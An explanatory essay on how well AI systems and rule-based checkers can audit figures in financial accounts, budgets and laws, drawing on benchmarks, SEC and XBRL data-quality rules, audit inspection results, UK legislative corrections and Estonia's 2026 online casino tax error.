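# Can AI systems reliably audit the numbers in official documents?

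## What it means to audit a number

Auditing the numbers in a document means checking whether they are right. Official documents contain many numbers, such as the profit in a company's accounts, the cost estimate attached to a bill, the enrollment table in a school district's bond disclosure, and the p-values in a medical paper. Investors, legislators and doctors act on these figures, and some are wrong. Accountants, editors and peer reviewers have long looked for the mistakes by hand, which is slow. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) interviewed financial experts, who estimated that checking the tables in one long financial report takes four hours on average. A company's annual report can occupy a large team for weeks.

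Programs now do part of this work. Some apply prewritten rules, such as adding up a column and comparing the sum with the stated total. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can look for problems in a document without a fixed list of rules. A checker is any program or AI model that searches a document for errors, and a flag is its report that something is wrong at a given place. A number can be right in one sense and wrong in another, so how much to trust a checker depends on what it has tested.

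### Four questions about one figure

A quantitative claim is a statement whose truth depends on a number, such as a total, a rate, a p-value or a cost estimate. An auditor can ask four things about it:

- Does it agree with the rest of the document? A total in the text should equal the same total in the table.
- Does it follow from its stated inputs? Rows should add up to their total, and a percentage should follow from the two numbers behind it.
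- Does it match the source record, meaning the ledger, certificate or dataset from which somebody took it?
- Is it true of the world?

A reader needs only the document to check whether its figures agree with each other, and can also check the arithmetic if the document includes the inputs. A failure of either check is an internal inconsistency. Checking a figure against its source requires a second document. Checking whether the figure is true requires evidence from outside the paperwork, such as a count of the cash or the pupils.

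Free cash, a figure from local government finance in Massachusetts, shows how much the answers can differ. It is the unrestricted money that a city or town has left from the previous year's operations. The municipality may not use it until the state's Director of Accounts has certified the amount, according to the Massachusetts Division of Local Services' *Free Cash* (2025). *More Items that Impact Free Cash*, by the current director, Deborah Wagner, describes a short calculation that starts with the undesignated fund balance, subtracts property taxes billed but not collected, adds the deferred revenue that belongs to those taxes, and subtracts deficits in other funds. For the town of Plymouth, the Massachusetts Division of Local Services' *Free Cash Certification* (2024) begins with $24,767,472. State staff subtracted $2,113,249 in uncollected property taxes and $868,738 in deficits and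 similar items. Deferred revenue is normally an addition, but Plymouth's was negative, so it reduced the total by another $1,539,899 to $20,245,586, which anyone can confirm with a calculator.

*Greenfield faces free cash limbo* (2026), an article in the Greenfield Recorder, reports that the state calculated the city of Greenfield's free cash at $3,001,275. All four questions apply to this figure. A budget could print it in the text and in a table, and the two would agree. It also follows from its inputs, assuming that the state did its usual sum on the city's balance sheet. But the state had not certified the figure because the accountant's books and the treasurer's books differed by $1.97 million, so it could not match both source records. In July 2026, nobody knew how much money Greenfield really had. The mayor hoped that someone had posted expenses twice. In June, the Greenfield Recorder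 reported, the finance director had told councilors that the gap might be a few million dollars or might only reflect payroll entries counted twice. The council took back its votes on ten capital expenses, and a committee recommended spending $75,000 on an accounting firm to reconcile the books.

Certifying a number does not establish that it is true. Wagner (2023), in *Notification of Free Cash Approval*, certified $8,507,983 for the general fund of the town of Braintree on the basis of an "un-audited balance sheet". A budget that repeats this number would match its source exactly even if the balance sheet were wrong.

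### Two errors, worked through

Lovering and colleagues built FIND, a benchmark of professional documents, each with an inconsistency inserted by a financial expert. These are planted errors, which are put in on purpose so that testers know the right answer, whereas natural errors are those made by a document's original writers.

Their paper opens with another example about free cash. A sentence gives the certified amount for fiscal year 2023 as $32,813,163, but the accompanying table gives $38,813,163. The two figures differ by one digit, or $6 million. Checking sums would not expose the conflict, because neither figure is a total of the numbers beside it. A checker has to recognize that the sentence and the table cell refer to the same quantity. Even then, the checker knows only that at least one figure is wrong. Both are plausible given the table's other entries, $38,970,525 for 2022 and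 $24,949,530 for 2021. An auditor would have to look up the state's certificate to find the correct number.

Adding up the rows does reveal the other error, which is in an enrollment table from a municipal bond disclosure. For 2019–2020 the table lists 180 pupils in pre-kindergarten, 1,507 in elementary school, 1,174 in middle school, 838 in junior high and 1,509 in high school. These sum to 5,208, but the printed total is 5,155, which is 53 fewer. The columns for the three later years add up exactly, which suggests that the table omits no category of pupil. So the conflict is very probably real, though the fault could lie in the total or in any of the rows. According to the sentence above it, the table covers five school years, but the version Lovering and colleagues reproduce has only four. Their annotation does not mention this discrepancy, which may be a natural error or the result of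 someone trimming a column to fit the page.

### The steps of an audit

An audit has roughly six steps, whoever carries it out: reading the figures, choosing which relations to test, computing, flagging, judging the flags, and correcting the document.

Many official documents are PDFs, which a program has to convert to text before it can work on the figures. Lovering and colleagues used conversion software and still had to edit some files by hand, replace others whose conversion had failed, and leave out charts. A digit lost or a column shifted during conversion can cause a false flag or hide a real error. Sometimes the figure is missing from the text. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) planted errors in the financial statements of 43 large American companies, one error at a time. In 119 of the 1,942 altered versions, the changed number did not appear in the text to be checked, so no checker could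 have found the error there.

What an audit can find depends mostly on which relations it checks. Panda wrote a rule-based checker around 15 accounting relations that held exactly in all the unaltered statements, for instance that assets equal liabilities plus equity. The program flagged none of those statements, but it missed 47% of the planted errors. At the strictest setting, the size of an error made almost no difference, because the program caught even tiny changes to numbers covered by a rule and missed a change of 20% where no rule applied. Panda then extended the list to 30 relations, and the program caught every planted error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. Some of the added rules were true only of complete information. One equated a company's capital expenditure with all its cash flow from investing, which also includes acquisitions and sales of investments. In correct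 accounts, the two amounts could differ by more than 1,000%.

Relations of this kind often come from knowledge of the field and are not stated in the document. For example, Massachusetts towns set aside a reserve, called overlay, for property-tax reductions. Wagner gives the rule that uncollected property taxes equal overlay plus deferred revenue. Applied to Plymouth's certificate, the rule implies an overlay of about $3.65 million. The certificate does not list overlay, but an auditor who knew the rule could look for that amount in the town's balance sheet.

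Computing is the easy part for ordinary software, except for rounding. In a table rounded to whole millions, three items of $1.4 million each appear as 1 and their total of $4.2 million appears as 4, so the column looks off by one even though it is correct. A checker therefore needs to tolerate small differences, but with a larger tolerance it misses more errors. Panda's 15 rules caught 52.8% of the planted errors when the program ignored differences below 0.01%, and 21.5% when it ignored differences below 5%.

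Flagging an error is of little use unless the system also gives its location and the reason for flagging it, because whoever checks the flag would otherwise have to repeat the search. Panda's program identified the altered line for only 62.6% of the errors it detected.

People then have to decide which flags are real, and they often disagree. Lovering and colleagues asked financial experts to grade flags from GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, as real inconsistencies, not inconsistencies, or unclear. The experts agreed on 58.8% of the items and had to settle their differences by discussion. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some flags are mistaken even though their arithmetic is right. When the team ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (also from 2025) on a draft of their own paper, the model flagged a sentence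 in the abstract that counted 136 legitimate flags out of 196, because a table implied about 148 out of 208. The team had deliberately left out 12 errors that people already knew about, but had not explained this in the abstract.

An accurate flag can still lead to a wrong correction. On the same draft, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a sentence that put the best scores on one set of documents at 7 to 11 percent, because the highest score in the table was 9. Its explanation identified the sentence as the mistake, but the table was out of date. The published paper keeps the sentence, and its table includes an 11. An editor who followed the explanation would have changed the sentence to match the table, making the paper consistent but wrong. Lovering and colleagues note that resolving a conflict often requires information from outside the document, and they left that task out of their benchmark.

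### Measuring a checker

As a hypothetical example, suppose a checker reviews 100 documents. Ten contain one error each. The other 90 are clean, meaning testers either know they contain no error of the kind being checked for or built them without one. The checker raises at most one flag per document, and each flag on a faulty document points to the real error.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
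| Contains an error | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| All | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Recall is the share of actual errors that the checker finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, 8 of 26, or 31%. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags as wrong, 18 of 90, or 20%. The base rate is the share of documents that contain an error before any check, here 10%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the checker.

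An accuracy score alone can hide how often a program flags correct statements. Of all the statements Panda generated, 97.8% contained a planted error, so a program that flagged every statement without reading it would have been 97.8% accurate, with perfect recall and a 100% false positive rate.

Recall is also much harder to establish than precision outside a laboratory. Experts can measure precision by grading a checker's flags, but to measure recall they must know every error in the documents, including those that no person or program has noticed. When testers plant the errors themselves, they have a complete list of what they planted. With natural errors, they can only count how many of the known ones a checker finds, and those may be easier to find than the rest.

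### When an error matters

None of these measures distinguishes a misplaced cent from a missing million. Accountants do this through materiality, the test of whether an error could change a reasonable reader's decision. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, treat an error as material if a reasonable person relying on the accounts would very probably think it mattered. The bulletin is a staff interpretation, not a Commission rule. The SEC published it as more companies were using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their reported earnings.

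The SEC staff's guidance was aimed mainly at the rule of thumb that an error under 5% is immaterial. In the staff's example, a company's misstatements together inflate net income by 4% and earnings per share by two cents. Its managers and auditor conclude that the error is immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The staff rejected that reasoning. They had no objection to using 5% as an initial step, but wrote that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

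In the example, if two cents is 4%, the company earned 50 cents a share and reported 52. If analysts had expected 51, the error would have hidden a missed forecast, one of the circumstances that the staff listed as capable of making a small error material. Others include masking a change in a trend, turning a loss into a profit, keeping a company within the terms of a loan, increasing managers' pay and concealing an unlawful transaction. Errors that cancel each other out can also be material. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, it reports the correct profit, and its revenue minus its expenses still equals that profit, so checking the arithmetic alone would find nothing. But if the overstatement of revenue is material, the staff regard the accounts as a whole as materially misleading.

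In practice, exceeding the 5% threshold does not settle whether an error is material either. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied letters between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most cases, managers judged an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a large margin. Managers have an interest in reaching that conclusion, and companies that correspond with the SEC may not be typical, but these judgments don't suggest that managers treat 5% as a fixed boundary.

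School districts do not file accounts under Bulletin 99, but its reasoning also applies to the enrollment table. The discrepancy of 53 pupils is about 1% of the 5,208 enrolled. If the rows are right, enrollment fell by 161 the following year, to 5,047, but the printed total implies a fall of only 108. A 1% error in the total therefore understates the decline by a third, and someone deciding whether to buy the district's bonds may care more about the decline than the total.

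## How often company accounts and public finances contain errors

A company's annual accounts have three main statements. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on one date, the income statement shows its profit or loss for the year, and the cash flow statement shows how its cash rose or fell. All three describe the same business, so certain figures in them must agree. Accountants call these required matches identities.

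Suppose a new firm raises $100,000 from its owners, borrows $50,000 from a bank, and buys goods for $20,000 that it sells for $30,000 in cash. At the end of the year, its only asset is $160,000 in cash. It owes the bank $50,000, and the remaining $110,000 is equity, the owners' share. In any correct balance sheet, assets equal liabilities plus equity, because equity is defined as what remains after debts. The firm's $10,000 profit appears on the income statement and, at most companies, again at the start of the cash flow statement. The cash flow statement ends with closing cash of $160,000, which matches the balance sheet.

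Some mistakes break an identity. If the accountant types the $50,000 loan as $5,000, the two sides of the balance sheet differ by $45,000. Other mistakes leave all three identities intact. If the firm records an imaginary $40,000 sale on credit, its assets rise by $40,000, because a customer now seems to owe it money, and its equity rises by the same amount through the extra profit. Multiplying every figure in a balance sheet by 1,000 also leaves it in balance.

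### Testing the identities with XBRL

Companies that report to the SEC label each figure in their accounts in XBRL, a machine-readable format, so a program can tell from the labels that two numbers on different pages both represent total assets. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of language-model tests built from real filings, describes the six linked files that make up a filing. One holds the figures, another specifies which figures should add up to which, and the other four cover definitions, layout, names and the relations between items.

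XBRL US, the nonprofit body that promotes the format in the United States, has a Data Quality Committee that writes rules for testing these files. By October 2026 it had approved 202 automated checks, according to XBRL US's *SEC Reporting*. XBRL US's *Element Values Are Equal* (2015) documents one of the oldest, which compares assets with the total of liabilities and equity for the same date and legal entity. The program first rounds both figures to the precision of the less precise one, so $3 million stated to the nearest million counts as equal to $3.1 million stated to the nearest hundred thousand. It then allows a small tolerance. In the sample message, assets of $340 million do not match liabilities and equity of $350 million. Since 2019 the rule has also tested whether cash flows from operations, investing and financing add up to the change in cash.

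If a company leaves out a figure that the rule requires, the test does not run, so an absence of flags can mean that the program never made the comparison. A flag can mean that the company entered a wrong value, put the wrong label on a correct one, or defined the sum incorrectly.

### What the rules find

The five rules with the most flags in the first half of 2024 produced 10,583 between them, according to XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2024). This was over 35% of all flags, which puts the total at about 30,000 or less. Few of the 10,583 concerned wrong sums. The most frequent problem, with 3,257 flags, was companies using labels of their own for earnings per share. Cash flow items in inappropriate places produced 2,542, incorrect relations between labels 2,213, and labels meant for a change of accounting standard 1,295. Only the fifth rule, with 1,276,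 tested arithmetic in the main statements. (The committee's notes contain what looks like a natural error. They number the rule on relations between labels 0181, but in XBRL US's *Approved Validation Rules* (2026) it is 0081.)

Wang and colleagues collected 4,545 of the committee's error messages, covering 372 companies from 2020 to 2024. The mix of errors was similar. Two rules that compare totals with their parts produced 462 messages, about 10%. Another 368 concerned negative values that should be positive under the rules.

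These figures don't give the share of filings that contain an error, because the committee counted flags but not the filings that passed. It told SEC staff in 2024 that it was working on a better denominator. One fault can also produce many flags. Most flags about cash flow presentation related to a single service provider, according to the notes of the next meeting, XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2025). Some flags are also false, because unusual cases can trigger a rule wrongly. Campbell Pryde, a committee member, recommended leaving each new rule in public use for a year before the SEC adopts it, so that the committee could find and fix these cases.

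The number of errors has fallen over time. XBRL US's *DQC Results* reports that errors of the kinds covered by the first rules dropped by 64% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. The SEC's filing system now runs some of the rules and warns companies when they trigger one. As of March 2025 it ran none of the rules for international accounting standards, and foreign companies had a higher rate of errors.

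Listed companies in the European Union file in a related format called ESEF. The committee has adapted some of its rules for ESEF, including one on calculations that reverse the standard order. XBRL International (2026) reported in October that the European Securities and Markets Authority would focus on the statement of changes in equity in its review of ESEF tagging for 2026. A supervisor's priorities suggest where it expects mistakes, but they don't show how many filings have inconsistent calculations.

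### A public float of $78

The cover page of a US annual report gives the company's public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. For fiscal year 2024, one company reported a float of $78 million in the human-readable version and $78 in its XBRL data, according to an SEC email published by XBRL US (2025).

SEC staff classed this as a scaling error. Accounts often print figures in thousands or millions, and whoever labels a figure has to supply the multiplier. A wrong multiplier leaves the digits correct but changes the amount, in this case by a factor of a million. The public float is not part of any total in the accounts, so checking the identities would not have exposed the mistake.

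Staff in the SEC's economic analysis division found scaling errors in public float when they reviewed a year's filings. They had already seen the problem by 2019, when they cited a company whose $800 million float appeared as $8 billion in the data and asked companies to check their figures (SEC, *Scaling Errors in Public Float*, 2019). Some companies were still misreporting their float six years later. In October 2025 the Data Quality Committee voted 9 to 0 for a package that included a rule on these errors, effective that December (XBRL US, *Data Quality Committee October 15, 2025 Meeting Notes*, 2025).

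The SEC mentions no financial loss in its email. The mistake probably misled people who used the data, since anyone ranking companies by size would have put this one near the bottom. It probably also made extra work for the staff, who had to deal with the same mistake twice.

### Restatements

A company that finds an error in accounts it has already published restates them in one of two ways. In a reissue, or "Big R" restatement, the company or its auditor has concluded that investors can no longer rely on the old accounts. The company must announce this to the SEC, as Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends* (2024) explains, and publish corrected versions. In a revision, or "little r" restatement, the company corrects the old figures when they next appear for comparison in a later report. Which one applies depends on how material the error is. The company's managers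 judge that first, and they have reasons to prefer a revision.

Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counted 391 restatements of both kinds in 2025, down from 477 in 2024 and the second-lowest number in 20 years. Part of the long decline in the number of restatements reflects a fall in the number of companies registered with the SEC, according to Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements*. PCAOB (2025), the regulator of company auditors, puts the rate of reissues alone at around 3% a year from 2005 to 2024.

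According to PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), that rate generally excludes investment funds, benefit plans and a 2021 wave of restatements by special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which are shell companies that raise money to buy a business. That year, SEC staff published a statement on how SPACs should account for their warrants, and SPACs filed over 1,000 restatements, compared with 13 in 2025. Many SPACs had made the same accounting choice and had to reverse it at the same time, so the 2021 total is weak evidence of how carefully companies in general kept their books.

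Whether something counts as debt or equity has been the most common subject of restatements in every year of Ideagen's data, and it came up in 27% of restatements in 2025. Moving an amount from equity to liabilities does not change their sum, so the balance sheet balances before and after the correction. Revenue recognition, which concerns when to record a sale as revenue, came second at 14%, and accounting identities can hold despite these errors too. Rules that test those identities would therefore miss many of the errors that lead companies to restate.

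An SEC rule requires companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on figures the company later restated, even if the error was an honest mistake. According to the National Law Review, the rule applies to revisions as well as reissues.

Managers also report each year on whether the company's internal controls over its accounts are effective. A study of 2013 to 2022 by the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), an industry body, found that reports of ineffective controls generally came after the company had announced a restatement, too late to warn of it. Mayer Brown's summary of the evidence contradicts its own heading. It states that about 70% of companies with restatements reported ineffective controls, compared with 80% of companies without and 55% of those that reissued their accounts, which would mean that companies that restated had better controls. The figures make sense if they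 are the shares reporting *effective* controls, so the error is probably a single wrong word, which a check of the arithmetic would not find. On that reading, more than half of the companies that reissued their accounts had reported that their controls were working.

### Deficient audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) also inspects a sample of audits each year. Its most serious published finding, a Part I.A deficiency, is that the auditor signed off without enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or the company's controls. An audit can have this deficiency even if the accounts are correct.

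Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) reports that 8% of the audits examined at the four largest firms in the 2025 inspections had such a deficiency. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each firm, and the rates ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG. The rates were much higher at the next two firms, with deficiencies in 10 of 29 audits at BDO and 9 of 27 at Grant Thornton. The combined rate for the six firms was about 12.5%, down from 26% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. Across all inspected firms, large and small, the rate was 39% in 2024 and 46% in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a separate rate of 66% for inspected audits of brokerage firms in 2025.

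The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because it considers them risky, so these percentages do not apply to all of a firm's audits.

The Big Four improved from 20% to 8% in a single year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that random variation produced this change at 1 in 14,000, a figure that the writer had Claude calculate and then checked. That all but rules out luck in the choice of audits, but it doesn't show whether audits got better or inspections got easier. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The blog's writer suspects that the regulator became more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement, although it had published one for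 a smaller improvement the year before. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings. The writer admits that this is speculation, and the draft reports that could test it are confidential by law. Without them, the 2025 rate is weak evidence that audits have improved as much as it suggests.

### The US government's accounts

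The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, either gives an opinion on the government's accounts or declines to. It does not publish an error rate for them. In *Financial Audit* (2026), dated March 19, GAO declined to give an opinion for fiscal years 2025 and 2024, as it had for every year since it began auditing the consolidated statements for fiscal 1997. This disclaimer of opinion means that the auditor could not get enough evidence and that any undetected errors could be both material and widespread.

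GAO gives three main reasons:

- The Defense Department has serious problems in its financial management. Its auditors reported 26 material weaknesses for 2025, meaning gaps in control that could let a material error through. The audits have had some benefit, since parts of the department reported finding more than $16 billion of assets and inventory that they had not been tracking.
- Federal bodies cannot adequately account for their dealings with each other. If one agency records that it owes another $100 million and the other expects $90 million, the two entries do not cancel out when the Treasury combines the accounts. The Treasury has worked with agencies to shrink these differences to amounts it considers immaterial, but GAO is not certain that this will last.
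- The process of preparing the combined statements has weaknesses. According to Treasury's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis*, the information comes from 167 entities.

About 32% of the federal government's reported assets were held by bodies whose 2025 accounts were unaudited, or whose auditors gave a qualified opinion or none. The figures for those assets are poorly supported, but not necessarily wrong. Of the 24 large agencies that must produce audited accounts, 15 received an unmodified opinion for 2025, meaning that the auditor found the accounts fair in all material respects. Six agencies received one in 1996, and more than 20 did in each year from 2011 to 2020.

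The Department of Education's auditor gave no opinion on its 2024 accounts because of errors in the data behind the department's assumptions about student loan costs (GAO, 2025). After three years of such disclaimers, the department received an unmodified opinion on its 2025 balance sheet, but its other statements remained unaudited.

GAO also declined to give an opinion on the government's long-term projections, largely because planned reductions in the growth of Medicare costs may not happen, an uncertainty that better bookkeeping would not remove.

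### Comparing the counts

| Measure | Latest figure | Population | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBRL rule flags | About 30,000 or less, first half of 2024 | Filings to the SEC | A failed test of labeled data, sometimes a false alarm |
| Restatements | 391 in 2025 | Companies registered with the SEC | A correction of published accounts, by reissue or revision |
| Reissues | Around 3% a year, 2005–2024 | The same, with some exclusions | A withdrawal of accounts as unreliable |
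| Part I.A deficiencies | 8% at the Big Four, 2025 | 256 audits, chosen mostly for risk | An audit with too little evidence |
| GAO opinion | Disclaimer, fiscal 2025 | The whole federal government | One judgment on all the statements |

Adding these figures together would be meaningless. Comparing 8% with 3% also doesn't show that audits go wrong more often than accounts, because the PCAOB looks for problems in the audits it samples, while companies report reissues themselves. The $78 public float was a tagging error in a filing whose printed figure was right. By contrast, the imaginary $40,000 sale would pass the XBRL rules and would become a restatement only if somebody discovered it, perhaps years later. The auditor's failure to test it might be a Part I.A deficiency, but only if inspectors chose that audit.

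These counts include only the errors that someone has found, so a falling number can mean either better accounts or less effective checking. In the PCAOB's data, 29% of the companies that reissued their accounts between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditors in the preceding year, compared with an average of 11% of all companies. Companies with troubled accounts may lose their auditors more often, or new auditors may find mistakes that the old ones missed. In the second case, some companies that kept their auditors probably have similar mistakes that nobody has noticed.

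## How often laws, budgets and government reports contain errors

Systematic counts of errors in laws, budgets and government reports are scarce. The best come from UK parliamentary committees and cover only statutory instruments, the detailed rules that ministers and public bodies make under powers granted by an Act. They don't separate numerical errors from wording errors. For budgets, cost estimates and official statistics, there is little beyond individual cases, which don't give an error rate. One such case is GAO's review of the savings claimed by the Department of Government Efficiency.

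### Corrections to regulations

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks the technical quality of almost all general statutory instruments, not their policy. In the 2024–26 session it examined 1,324 instruments and reported 138 of them to Parliament, about 10%, according to its April 2026 report, *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*. It cited defective drafting 49 times, failure to follow proper legislative practice 52 times, and doubt about whether the minister had the power to make the instrument 21 times. In 18 cases the committee only wanted an explanation, which does not necessarily mean that anything was wrong. Without those cases, the share is 9%. The count excludes small, obvious mistakes, which the committee's lawyers dealt with by letter. The share of instruments reported varied widely by department. The committee reported 8 of the Ministry of Defence's 22 instruments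 but only 4 of the Treasury's 140.

The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee counts the instruments that departments issue to correct earlier ones. Its *Work of the Committee in Session 2019–21* (2021) reports that 33 of the 326 instruments laid between 19 December 2020 and 27 April 2021 were corrections. That is 10.1%, double the 5% that the committee regards as tolerable. Departments also had to correct 17 of the memoranda that explain the instruments. Officials were writing pandemic and Brexit rules at great speed that winter, so the 10.1% rate may be unusually high. It is close to the Joint Committee's 10% only by coincidence, because one new instrument can correct several faulty ones and some faults are never corrected.

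Typographical errors in statutory instruments get a correction slip, while substantive errors require a new instrument, which the government issues free of charge. Penny Mordaunt, then Leader of the House of Commons, gave figures for 2016 to 2022 in a written answer, *Statutory Instruments* (2023). There were 23 free replacements in 2016, 112 in 2021 and 66 in 2022. The totals for the seven years were 400 free replacements and 523 correction slips. Nobody centrally counts replacements issued in other ways, so 400 is a minimum.

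Checking a text before it becomes law seems to help. Before laying an affirmative draft, which Parliament must approve, departments routinely send it to the lawyers of the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments. Only one of the 138 reported instruments was such a draft, although the Lords committee says affirmative instruments normally make up about a fifth of its caseload. Most of the others were already law when the Joint Committee saw them. In its reply, which the Joint Committee published in July 2026, the government mentions better training, revised internal processes and more involvement by senior officials, but no target for reducing errors.

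The committees' own figures also contain conflicts. In a text version of the Lords report, a table lists 45 instruments from the business department but gives its share of the 1,227 total as 11.83%, which would be 145. The column also adds up to 1,227 only if the entry is 145. Both checks give the same number, so the correction is fairly safe, but only the original PDF would show whether the committee or the conversion software dropped the 1. The committee also attributes 12.9% of the 85 instruments it highlighted to the transport department, but the table lists ten, or 11.8%. The Joint Committee's grounds for reporting add up to 156, whereas its list of instruments with more than one ground implies 155. None of these conflicts changes a conclusion in either report.

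In Wales, a Senedd committee complained of a "high volume" of errors without giving a rate. Senedd Research's *Senedd Committee concerned at “high volume” of errors in subordinate legislation* (2024) describes an order on firefighters' pensions in which the English and Welsh versions of one paragraph had opposite meanings, although both have equal legal status. The committee raised 27 technical points on another draft, about imports of animals, which referred to an "appropriate authority" without defining the term. The minister asked the Senedd to approve the draft despite these problems because the power to make it would expire at the end of 2022, and the Senedd did. Since January 2025 the committee has tracked whether the government corrects the errors it reports, according to the Senedd's *Ongoing monitoring of statutory instruments*.

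### Estonia stops taxing online casinos

In December 2025, Estonia's parliament voted to lower the tax on remote gambling from 6% to 4% in steps of half a percentage point, starting with 5.5% in 2026. But the clause for 2026 applied the tax only to "skill games", so online casinos owed nothing on games of chance such as roulette. Only the 2026 provisions had this gap, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*.

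Tanel Tein, the member of parliament who led the amendments, said in a statement quoted in ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* that a Finance Ministry comment in September introduced the term "skill games". He said a correction in November removed it, but it returned in the version for the second reading, which parliament approved. Some accounts describe the error as a missing term and others as an extra one. Both are fair, because adding "games of chance" or deleting "skill games" would have fixed the clause.

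Parliament passed the bill on December 3 and the president signed it on December 18, according to SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed*. *From Slip-Up to Solution*, an article about the AI tool that followed, says ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the president's office were among those who missed the error, though it wrongly describes the bill as a tax increase. These safeguards may have been weaker than that list suggests. Finance Minister Jürgen Ligi, who opposed the bill, told ERR that it had skipped the usual approval rounds, which made such mistakes more likely. He blamed parliament for the error, while Tein blamed Ligi's officials.

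A person found the error. In January 2026 Aivar Kokk, a member of parliament's Finance Committee, told ERR that the year's tax did not cover online casino games (SBC News, *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax*). According to SoloAzar, Kokk said the problem had already come up in the committee's discussions. If that was before the vote, someone noticed the error in time but nobody acted on it. In February parliament approved a correction that took effect on March 1. It was not retrospective, so the state could not collect the tax for January and February (SBC News, *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole*, 2026).

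The parliament's administrative office, the Riigikogu Chancellery, dismissed an adviser who had made the error while processing the bill. Its director, Antero Habicht, called the dismissal a penalty for a serious breach of duty and said the error was the trigger but not the only cause, according to SBC News' *Estonia iGaming hub plans hit roadblock as long-serving adviser dismissed*. He did not publicly explain the other circumstances. The adviser had worked there for more than three decades and planned to challenge the dismissal in court, according to SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal*. Ligi thought the dismissal seemed unfair.

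Checking the arithmetic or the tax rate would not have exposed the mistake, which was in the choice of games to tax. Suppose an online casino earns €1 million a month from roulette and nothing from skill games. The legislators meant it to pay 5.5% of €1 million, or €55,000. Under the clause they passed, it owed 5.5% of its earnings from skill games, which was zero.

A checker could still have found the error by comparing clauses or documents. The provisions for 2026 differed from those for later years, with no stated reason. The state budget also assumed €27 million from remote gambling tax in 2026, which made little sense if most remote gambling was exempt. Neither comparison requires difficult mathematics, but a checker has to recognize that a definition in one place determines a sum of money in another.

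Press coverage of the case is also inconsistent about when the rate reaches 4%. Two SBC News articles give 2028, and two others give 2029. Annual cuts of half a point from 5.5% in 2026 bring the rate to 4.5% in 2028 and 4% in 2029.

### What the mistake cost

Published figures for the cost of Estonia's casino tax error range from about €2 million to $28 million, mostly because they cover different periods. ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error* gives the Finance Ministry's figures. The $28 million figure comes from the headline of a July 2026 WIRED story, which appears in AInauten's *The $28 Million Mistake That Inspired Estonia’s AI ‘Fuckup Finder’*.

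| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About €2 million | The average monthly tax from remote gambling in the past |
| €4 million | The ministry's estimate for January and February 2026, the untaxed months |
| €27 million | The ministry's budget forecast for the whole of 2026 |
| $28 million | Probably a full year at €2 million a month |

The last entry is an inference. Twelve months at €2 million is €24 million, or $28 million at about $1.17 per euro. On that reading, the headline figure is what the error would have cost if nobody had corrected it all year. The state actually lost about €4 million, minus donations.

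The ministry had invited casinos to donate what they would have owed. Estonia has 41 remote gambling operators, and by the time of ERR's report in February, eight companies had given about €497,000. Half went to the ministry and half directly to the Cultural Endowment, which depends on gambling tax. A ministry official said this was just over a quarter of the tax the state could have collected by then. Companies had until the end of the year to give more. The state therefore probably lost between €3 million and €4 million for January and February, unless many more casinos paid later.

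### A checker built in a day

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, read about the mistake and wondered whether AI would have caught it. *From Slip-Up to Solution* reports that he gave the existing law and the newly passed amendment to Claude and Google's Gemini and asked whether there were inconsistencies. Both found the problem at once. The article does not give the model versions, but he ran the test soon after the news broke in January 2026, so both models were older than the ones available now.

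Two chatbots found this error when given the right pair of documents and a question that did not give the answer away. The test provides little evidence of what share of such errors they would catch, because Ilves chose the documents knowing that they contained an error. A checker that catches only one such error in five would still pass a one-item test a fifth of the time. A proper test would need many bills with known errors, including dull ones that never reached the news, as well as bills without errors.

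Ilves then built a tool called Apsakaleidja, which checks every draft bill submitted to parliament. The Riigikogu publishes its drafts as open data, so a program can download them. Ilves, who is not a programmer, had an AI coding service called Lovable write most of the software. The work took three or four hours over one day, and the hardest part was downloading the full texts reliably. The prime minister shared the tool within two hours of its release, and Ilves demonstrated it on television that evening.

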